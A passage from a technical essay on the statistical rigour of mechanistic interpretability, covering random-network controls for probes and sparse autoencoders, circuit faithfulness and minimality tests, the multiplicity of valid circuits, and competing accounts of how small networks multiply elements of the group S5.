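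One test in the study missed a real effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of a similar cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as comparable random components. When the score covered the whole text instead of a single token, this ratio fell to 1.28. The cue was still changing the answer, but the new score barely distinguished the important components from the random ones.

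This rule is consistent with the principle that a researcher who counts a success in favour of a hypothesis must count a failure against it, provided that a failure still lowers the hypothesis's probability somewhat. How much it does so depends on how often the test detects real effects. If a claim has a probability of 0.5, and would pass the test with probability 0.3 if true and 0.05 if false, a pass raises its probability to 0.86 and a failure lowers it to 0.42. "Not established" is a fair description of a claim that fails such a test. If a true claim would instead pass with probability 0.9, a failure would lower the claim's probability to about 0.10, and "probably false" would be more accurate.

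### Networks with random weights

A researcher can also keep the method and change the network. If the method finds the favoured explanation in a network that lacks the mechanism, finding it in the trained network is weak evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis made a large number of comparisons without correcting for them. The paper proposes testing interpretability methods on networks that have learned nothing:

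1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score.
2. Give the same architecture random weights, apply the method in exactly the same way, and record the score again.
3. Repeat the second step with new random weights, and count how often a random network scores at least as well as the trained one.

With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are just enough to get below 0.05.

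The paper tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. They did much better than random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on random versions of BERT. Random layers can preserve a lot of information about which words a review contains, so a probe could learn from its own training labels that "dull" is a bad sign. Its accuracy would then come from counting words rather than from anything BERT had learned about sentiment.

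Other findings held up. Probes for parts of speech still did significantly better on the trained BERT than on random versions, but only in the middle layers and by a smaller margin than against the usual baseline.

The third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained model's embeddings (the vectors that tokens start with) and had random weights only in the later layers. A probe had an R² of about 0.12 on the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. The early trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the difference was clear by the final layers. A researcher who used the embeddings as the only baseline would have credited training with an improvement that random layers also produce.

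### Interpretable features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on the features that sparse autoencoders learn from a model's activations. Researchers often score the interpretability of these features automatically. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it, such as "names of months". A language model then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages are ones on which the feature is active. The feature scores highly if these judgments are accurate.

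Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some versions, each random weight matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained one. These versions are a closer control than ordinary starting weights, which can differ greatly in size from trained ones. In another control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

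In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the scores for the random vectors were close to chance. But random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random weights for one-layer transformers and for models trained on chess games.

The descriptions of features in the random models could well be accurate. Those features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and a description such as "the word 'the'" can be correct whether or not the network has learned anything. In the trained models, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, but the interpretability score didn't reflect this. A high score is therefore evidence that a description fits a feature, but weak evidence that the feature is part of a computation the network learned.

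### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Methods that intervene on activations can fail the same test. To check whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers sometimes train an alignment map, which translates activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, copy one variable's coordinates from the first run into the second, translate the result back into activations, and let the second run finish. The score is the percentage of these swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search, one such method, normally uses linear maps, which can rotate the coordinates but not bend them.

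Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that every layer preserves all the information in the input, that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that can produce it, and that the network solves the task.

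The last assumption excludes random networks, so Sutter and colleagues tested those by experiment. They used the name-completion task, in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible non-linear map, Pythia models with random weights scored 100%, although they couldn't do the task. On another task, judging whether two pairs of vectors are either both equal or both unequal, a small random network scored over 80%.

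The map probably performs most of the computation in these cases. A random network's activations can still contain the whole sentence, so a powerful enough map can compute the variable from them and then set activations that make the network output the predicted name. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model. A linear map's success is therefore better evidence, but only if the network stores the relevant information linearly, which researchers have to defend separately.

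The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a perfect map or that the map will work on new inputs. For one algorithm on the equality task, even the non-linear map scored about 50%, and follow-up experiments suggested that the map wasn't powerful enough. So researchers can't assume that a flexible map will score high, or that a high score is meaningful. The matched control is to train the same kind of map, with the same data, on a random version of the network.

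### The objection that random networks are easy to beat

A random network is a weak control because it differs from the trained one in nearly every way, including that it can't do the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test "a very low bar" and lists more demanding comparisons, such as partly trained networks, networks with random weights in only one block, and networks altered in ways that preserve performance on the task.

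In the film-review example, passing a control that uses random networks may add little evidence. After word counting failed, the odds of the reversing head against the phrase table were 2.5 to 1. Suppose a method reports a reversing head in 90% of networks that have one and in only 5% of random networks. The 5% doesn't affect these odds, because nobody thinks that a classifier with 90% accuracy has random weights. The change in the odds depends on the 90% and on how often the method would report a reversing head in a network that uses a phrase table. If it would do so 80% of the time, a positive report raises the odds only to 2.8 to 1. If it would do so 10% of the time, the odds rise to 22.5 to 1.

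The test on random networks is still worth running because it takes little effort and a bad result is informative. A method that regularly finds reversing heads in random networks will probably find them in phrase-table networks too. To measure how often the method finds reversing heads in phrase-table networks, the researcher could build several classifiers that use phrase tables, check that they also get about 90% of the negated reviews right, and apply the method to them. But the result would cover only phrase tables like the ones the researcher built, and training might produce a different kind.

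## Faithfulness tests and the many circuits that pass them

Matched controls usually test a claim about one head or one direction. Researchers who think they have found all the parts of a network that perform a task check whether those parts, together called a circuit, reproduce the network's behaviour by themselves. If they don't, the researchers have left something out. A circuit that passes this test is called faithful, but many other circuits in the same network may pass it too. Researchers disagree about whether such circuits are different mechanisms or different descriptions of one mechanism.

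### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The best-known example is GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven groups by function. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. When they replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with averages, the logit difference was about 87% of the full model's.

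Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give a more general definition. For a network M, a circuit C and a score s, such as the logit difference,

faithfulness(M, C) = average of |s(M(x), y) − s(C(x), y)|ᵏ

The average is over inputs x with right answers y, and k is 1 or 2. This score is a distance, so zero is perfect. A circuit can do well on a percentage like Wang and colleagues' 87% and still do badly on this score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on every sentence, while the circuit's is 5 on half of them and 1 on the rest. The circuit's average is 100% of the model's, but with k = 1 its distance from the model is 2.

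Wang and colleagues added two other criteria. A circuit is complete if removing any set of its components does about as much damage to the circuit as to the full network. For example, the film-review classifier with both a reversing head and a phrase table reaches 90% accuracy with either one alone. A circuit with the head but not the table is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes the head, the circuit falls to 55% while the full network stays at 90%, so the circuit is incomplete.

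A circuit is minimal if, for every component in it, removing that component affects performance, either on its own or after some of the others have been removed. The second case allows for backup components. In a circuit with both the head and the table, removing the table alone changes nothing, but removing it once the head is gone lowers performance by 35 points, so the table belongs in the circuit.

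These two criteria are hard to check in full because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Researchers can only sample the subsets or search for ones that violate the criteria.

### Tests on six published circuits

Shi and colleagues replaced the search with statistical tests. They defined circuits by their edges, meaning the connections between components, and proposed three strict requirements:

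- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to get the higher score. The researchers allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are statistically unrelated to the full network's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant one. To obtain irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

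They applied these tests to two circuits that programmers had built into artificial models and four that researchers had discovered in transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Describing a function in computer code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
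| Choosing a year later than a given one | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Of the name-completion circuit's three failures, the one on the equivalence test is less serious than it looks, because that test doesn't measure how far the circuit's score is from the full model's. A circuit that kept 87% of the logit difference on every sentence would fail, since it would score below the full model every time. If the model always scored 3, a circuit that scored 5 on half the sentences and 1 on the others would pass.

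A test with few examples is also easy to pass, because each test assumes that the circuit meets the requirement unless the data contradict this. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns in its methods that failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't establish that two things are equivalent.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Shi and colleagues' other tests put the burden of proof on the circuit. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. If that were true, the probability of it beating all 29 of 29 randomly drawn circuits would be at most 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, so 29 wins in a row are enough to reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

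The difficulty of beating random circuits depends on how the researcher draws them. Those with as many edges as the candidate circuit are the easiest to beat. Larger ones are harder because they preserve more of the network, and some may contain the whole candidate. A companion test compares the damage from removing the candidate with that from removing a random circuit. Shi and colleagues concluded that the published circuits were very different from random ones, although removing 20% of the edges in two of the published circuits made little difference.

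Later work has made the controls stricter. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* uses random circuits that match the candidate's size and layers, and adds a control assembled from circuits for other tasks in the same model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which aims at provable guarantees, separates several meanings of "minimal". The weakest requires only that the circuit have at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness. A stronger one requires that removing any single component break faithfulness, but a circuit can meet it and still be larger than necessary. For example, if one component adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. The strongest requires that no smaller circuit be faithful.

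Researchers can check the strongest version directly if the circuit is tiny, because a program can test every subset of its edges. A circuit with eight edges has only 256 subsets. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way of training a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. The resulting circuits had 3 to 1,976 edges. On an induction task, the model scored 1.00 when intact, 0.00 without the circuit and 0.96 without a random set of edges of the same size. But the extra training changes the network, so a circuit found this way is weaker evidence about the original model than about the condensed one. When the researchers swapped an internal variable from Wang and colleagues' account of name completion, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed model and 64.5% in the original.

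None of these comparisons singles out one circuit. A network with 100 edges contains about 17 trillion possible circuits of 10 edges. Even if a candidate of that size is more faithful than 97% of them, about 500 billion others could be just as faithful.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) looked for multiple circuits in trained language models. The models' task was to copy a word from a list of random words. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target.

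They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and three samples of words per condition, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. ACDC, a standard algorithm, found each circuit by removing edges one at a time whenever this hardly changed the model's predictions.

Every circuit beat all 100 random sets with the same number of edges. A circuit that was better than only 97% of such sets would beat all 100 less than 5% of the time. But the random edges didn't have to connect, so many of the sets probably couldn't carry information from the input to the output and were easy to beat. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six, which is more impressive.

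The circuits nevertheless differed in structure. Makou and colleagues measured overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index between bands averaged 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Two circuits of 2,000 edges with an index of 0.37 share about 1,080 edges. Circuits found for the same band from different samples of words were only slightly more alike, at 0.39 in the largest model.

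A researcher who compared one circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily conclude that the model copies them by different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues argue that it doesn't:

- On average, a circuit was only two or three percentage points more accurate on its own band than on the others.
- The edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unstable.
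- When the researchers copied an activation from a run on one band into a run on another, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. Copying within a band worked equally well.

They also checked that their procedure could detect two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or looking up the answer in a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So if the frequency bands had relied on mechanisms as different as these, the procedure would probably have detected the difference.

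The rest of the evidence is less conclusive. The copied activations mostly came from late layers, where the network may already have computed the answer, so two networks that used different methods could both pass that test. Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

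One of their results may be misleading. They report that edges found in only one band helped the other bands almost as much as their own. In the largest model, adding these edges to the ones common to all bands raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. But 76 points is the entire accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuit, and they also report that edges found in only one band close almost none of that gap. The added edges therefore probably included many that several bands share, which would explain why they helped every band.

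On balance, the experiments support a single copying mechanism at the level of attention heads, but they don't support any particular list of edges as the mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended in the way induction requires were in the part common to every band.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers can test every circuit in a very small network, but not in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time.

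They next tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. They accepted a gate as a neuron's label if the neuron's activations could be split into a 0 group and a 1 group so that the neuron behaved like that gate. Each circuit had about 536 acceptable interpretations on average, and there were more than 45,000 in total.

One neuron can fit several labels. Suppose its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if the researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if only 2 counts as "on".

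Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched its internal variables. They tested each candidate match by changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network, and accepted only perfect scores. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 matches, at least one for each algorithm.

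Two algorithms can compute XOR using different intermediate checks. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. When both inputs are 1, the first algorithm's two checks ("at least one" and "both") are true, while both of the second's are false. A researcher who tested only one of these algorithms could have found a perfect match and stopped there.

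The total of 45,000 exaggerates the problem. The study counts a circuit with an unnecessary connection separately from the same circuit without it, and treats one algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations. But the method also missed some explanations, because it didn't consider gates spread over several neurons. Two different algorithms passed regardless of how we count the circuits.

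Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding more than about four gates did not reduce them further. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so they may allow fewer explanations per task than their size suggests, but nobody has shown that they allow only one.

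### When analysts make different choices

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers run the circuit. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains at least one of them. Makou and colleagues found that this lenient method raised the accuracy of the edges common to all bands by 22 to 85 percentage points. In the largest model, accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%.

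Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven such choices together to test whether two competent analysts would give compatible accounts of the same model. Their accounts would need to be compatible if companies used circuits as evidence in documents required by the EU's AI Act. The study used GPT-2 small on a name-completion task. The choices included how the search scored edges, the type of ablation, the measure of success, the threshold for circuit size and the wording of the prompts.

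Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed set of rules then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how widely it was spread. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of combinations. The most common statement (41%) was that the circuit was widely spread and mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers.

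Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%, but overlap is a poor measure for circuits of such different sizes. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is 0.1%. About 18% of all pairs had one circuit of each of these sizes.

Mahale therefore also compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement. The layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs. This average includes circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which all led to the same statement. With the original statements, smaller circuits disagreed in 34% to 58% of pairs. Random circuits of equal size disagreed in 42% of pairs, compared with 27% for discovered ones, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the model.

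### Are the circuits interchangeable?

Makou and colleagues' result suggests an objection to Mahale's study: perhaps the analysts found different circuits that all do the same thing. Mahale's reply uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two circuits are right or wrong on the same examples, after allowing for chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples by chance, and kappa is zero. In Mahale's study, circuits agreed on 60% of examples and kappa was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

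This is right for many of them, but for an uninteresting reason. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. If the task is to choose between two names, 51% is barely above chance. Two circuits performing at chance will make unrelated mistakes, and neither faithfully explains the model.

The larger circuits are a more serious problem for the view that one mechanism underlies them all. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where the circuits agreed on 92% of examples. If they performed the same computation, we might expect the same sentences to be difficult for all of them. But the ablated parts of the network interfere with each circuit, which could cause unrelated mistakes even when the computation is the same.

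Makou and colleagues' own data suggest that kappa can't establish whether two circuits use different mechanisms. Kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. If a low kappa meant different mechanisms, circuits for the same kind of word would have less similar mechanisms than circuits for different kinds, which seems implausible.

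Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method, including the measure of success, so some of Mahale's analysts were answering different questions. One measure scores a circuit by how much damage removing it does, and another by how well the circuit works alone. A set of edges can do well on the first and badly on the second. For example, if the set includes only one of the two inputs an AND gate needs, removing it stops the gate from working, but the set can't make the gate work alone.

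I think both studies' main warnings hold. Different edges are weak evidence of different mechanisms, and a circuit found with one set of choices is weak evidence about where in the model the mechanism lies.

### How much more data would help

Some of the variation may be statistical noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured it by bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples with replacement, so some examples appeared more than once and others not at all. They used each dataset to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they used new examples from the same source or paraphrased the prompts.

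The noise starts with individual edges. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied from one input to the next by about half its average size. Estimates from a common approximation, which uses gradients to avoid testing every edge separately, often varied by more than their average size. The search keeps or drops each edge based on its score, so a small change in score can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

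Changing the settings could have a larger effect than changing the data. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two searches with different settings on the task of choosing a later year returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of examples. On name completion, the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of examples, so differences between them are weak evidence of how many good explanations exist.

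Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. For example, more reviews wouldn't separate the reversing head from the phrase table if the same circuit were equally faithful under both explanations. Instability may shrink with more examples or better estimates, but their experiments don't show how much would remain. They recommend reporting how much circuits overlap under resampling, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

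### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A pragmatic reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation. In their study of small networks, Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control what a network does. They cite the dispute over dormant routes, in which Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that it predicts and controls the model's answers. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

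This is a good defence of a limited claim. A developer who wants to know which edges to remove to stop a model from copying can use any of Makou and colleagues' circuits, because removing any one of them almost eliminates copying on that task. The developer doesn't need to know whether another circuit would also work.

The comparison with physics is less convincing for mechanisms inside a network, because the two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, while two explanations of a network may agree only on the tests researchers have run. To predict how the film-review classifier will handle new phrases, a developer therefore needs to find out whether it reverses sentiment or looks phrases up, even if both explanations have perfect faithfulness scores on the original reviews.

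## Two rival accounts of how networks multiply group elements

Researchers have faced a real version of the film-review problem in a network small enough to study completely. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) showed that the network had not simply memorised its answers, and proposed a mechanism. Within a year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different mechanism for the same kind of network on the same task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argued that each team had described part of what the network does.

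### The task

A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row amounts to an operation in the set, and every operation has one that undoes it. The six ways to rearrange three cards form a group. We can name each one by the order it produces from ABC, so BAC swaps the first two cards and ACB swaps the last two. To multiply BAC by ACB, we do the right-hand one first, which gives ACB, and then swap the first two cards to get CAB. Doing them in the opposite order gives BCA. The multiplication table has 6 × 6 = 36 entries.

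Most of the experiments used S₅, the group of rearrangements of five objects, which has 120 elements and 14,400 ordered pairs of elements. The network receives two elements, *a* and *b*, as arbitrary labels and has to output their product, *ab*. The researchers train it on 40% of the pairs and test it on the other 8,640.

The main network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on *a* to a number that depends on *b*, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is called ReLU. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs:

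score(c) = Σᵢ uᵢ(c) × ReLU(lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b))

Anyone can read the numbers l, r and u from the weights. The dispute is about what they mean.

### Memorisation as the defeated shortcut

The trained networks give the right answer for nearly all the pairs of group elements left out of training, so they must do more than store the training answers, which is the obvious shortcut. A network that only stored those answers would do no better than random guessing on the other pairs, and would get about one in 120 right.

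Early in training, though, memorisation does explain their behaviour. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, trained twenty networks on S₅. All of them got every training pair right by step 390, but their accuracy on new pairs stayed at chance for tens of thousands of steps and then jumped. The median network reached 95% at step 64,050. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

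Accuracy on new pairs can't show whether a trained network still has memorized answers alongside a general method. Chughtai and colleagues checked this by deleting the part of the hidden layer that they thought carried the general method, then measuring the loss on the training pairs. In four networks trained on S₅, the average loss was 11.7, compared with 4.8 for giving all 120 answers equal probability, so the networks had no usable store of answers left.

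The network's high accuracy on pairs it had never seen is about as decisive as evidence against a shortcut can be. It shows that the network computes products by some method that generalizes to new pairs. But any such method would produce high accuracy, so the result can't help anyone choose between two of them.

### The representation account

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. For three cards, we can use matrices that reorder a list of three. With slashes between the rows, BAC times ACB is

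(0 1 0 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 1) × (1 0 0 / 0 0 1 / 0 1 0) = (0 0 1 / 1 0 0 / 0 1 0)

and the matrix on the right turns ABC into CAB, as it should.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*.
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them, which gives the matrix for *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c*, and uses the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the score.

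If *c* is the right answer, undoing it puts every card back, which gives the largest possible trace. With the card matrices, the trace is the number of cards that *ab* and *c* put in the same position. For the product CAB, the answer CAB scores 3, while ACB, BAC and CBA score 1, and ABC and BCA score 0.

The card matrices split into smaller representations, which are called irreducible when they can't be split further. The network studied most closely used two irreducible representations of S₅. The sign representation assigns +1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the trace of each matrix is the number of matching positions minus one.

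The account's predictions could have failed. The traces of those two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and the two representations accounted for nearly all the input weights for *a* and *b*. When the researchers deleted the hidden-layer directions corresponding to the standard matrix of *ab*, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Deleting the directions for *a* and *b* separately had no effect.

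Step 2 was the weak point, because the researchers worked out how individual neurons multiply only for the sign representation, where the "matrices" are single numbers. They expected the network to multiply larger matrices in a similar way, but only sketched how. The alternatives they tested were memorisation and variations within their own account, such as other representations. In an appendix, they mentioned that a plot of the embeddings showed clusters matching the cosets of a subgroup, but said it was hard to tell whether this was meaningful.

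### The coset account

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The rearrangements ABC and BAC form one, because both leave the third card in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset. For example, CAB and CBA form a coset, and both put card C first.

Stander and colleagues proposed that the network's neurons detect whether the product belongs to particular cosets, and that the output layer combines the results. On this account, the network never multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of signs.

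A neuron can check whether card C comes first. The second operation, *b*, happens first and moves C to some position. Then *a* fills the first place with the card from some position. C ends up first if the two positions are the same, which the neuron can test by subtracting one from the other. In the example, *b* is ACB, which moves C to position 2, and *a* is BAC, which fills the first place from position 2, so the neuron computes 2 − 2 = 0 and doesn't fire. If the difference is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the scores of CAB and CBA, the two orders that start with C. ReLU turns negative differences into 0, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to detect those.

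With three cards and three positions, there are nine such checks, and only the right answer escapes every penalty. S₅ needs 25.

If every penalty were one point, each answer would lose a point for every card it put in the wrong place. When the correct answer is CAB, the scores are 0 for CAB, −2 for ACB, BAC and CBA, and −3 for ABC and BCA. These are the matrix method's scores minus three, so apart from this constant, the two mechanisms can match on the score of every answer, not just on which answer is best. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between traces and the number of shared cosets, and argued that the evidence from scores fitted their account equally well.

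Their own evidence came from the neurons' inputs. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the rearrangements of six objects, and for each neuron they searched every subgroup for the one whose cosets fitted best. In most neurons, the input hardly varied within a coset. The representation account doesn't predict this, since a neuron could use any combination of matrix entries, and most combinations would give many more distinct values.

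They also removed the neurons that didn't fit any subgroup, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because more than 99% of neurons fit a subgroup, so few were removed. A stricter threshold for fit removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, still without reducing median accuracy. Even this doesn't count against the representation account, because in the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 126 of the 128 neurons belonged to one of the two representations, so almost the same neurons matter under both accounts.

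Unlike the earlier team, Stander and colleagues compared their mechanism with a named rival. They became confident in their mechanism after a series of interventions, such as swapping the weights that read *a* and *b*, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value. If neurons detect whether a difference is zero, the absolute value should help, because one neuron can then respond to both positive and negative differences. The loss fell sharply, and they argued that the representation account could not explain this.

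### A control network without cosets

Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so a network trained on it can't be using the coset mechanism that Stander and colleagues described.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
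|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for *a* and *b* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had an effect in the same direction. The loss also fell in both cases when the absolute value replaced ReLU. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and Wu and colleagues argue that the x/2 terms cancel across neurons. Switching to the absolute value then roughly doubles all the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

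So the interventions could have refuted the coset account, but it gained little support by passing them. Chughtai and colleagues treat modular addition as a case of their own algorithm, which uses representations. If they are right, a network that uses representations passes the test that was supposed to count against the representation account.

### How the two accounts fit together

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. All 100 S₅ networks they examined had both properties.

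The three-card group shows how this is possible. Each rearrangement of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle with corners A, B and C, and the 2 × 2 matrices for these movements are a representation. A neuron's input could be the horizontal position of one corner after the movement. This number is a combination of matrix entries, as the representation account requires. It also depends only on where that corner lands, so it is the same for every rearrangement in a coset.

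For the standard representation of S₅, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set (ρ is the usual symbol for a representation). They proved that any function with both earlier properties must have this form.

Neither property implies the other. The trace of the standard representation of S₅ is a combination of matrix entries, but it isn't constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. Conversely, functions that are constant on cosets often mix several irreducible representations, so this property doesn't explain why the neurons use only one.

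In their account, the network has one or more neurons for each ordered pair of points, which compare where *a* moves one point with where *b* moves the other. These neurons all measure position along the same direction. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 5² = 25 neurons.

This explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned the standard representation of S₅ much more often than the standard representation multiplied by the sign, though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set for the sign-multiplied version has ten points, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons. An account based only on matrix size cannot explain the difference.

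### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by how much each one helps to prove about a network's accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should let a program prove that accuracy is high with less computation.

Their program takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, then does the following:

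1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, meaning how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong one.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

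Suppose the right answer wins by 4 points in the idealised network. If the differences between the two networks can change that margin by at most 3 points, the right answer must also win in the real network. If they could change it by as much as 5, the program can't guarantee the answer for that pair, even if the real network gets it right. A false explanation can therefore make the guarantee low, but it can't make it false.

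With ρ-sets, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so one run is enough to find its margin. The whole calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair.

The average guarantee across the 100 networks was 50.4% with ρ-sets and 0% with cosets. The representation account, which left the multiplication step as a black box, gave no useful guarantee either.

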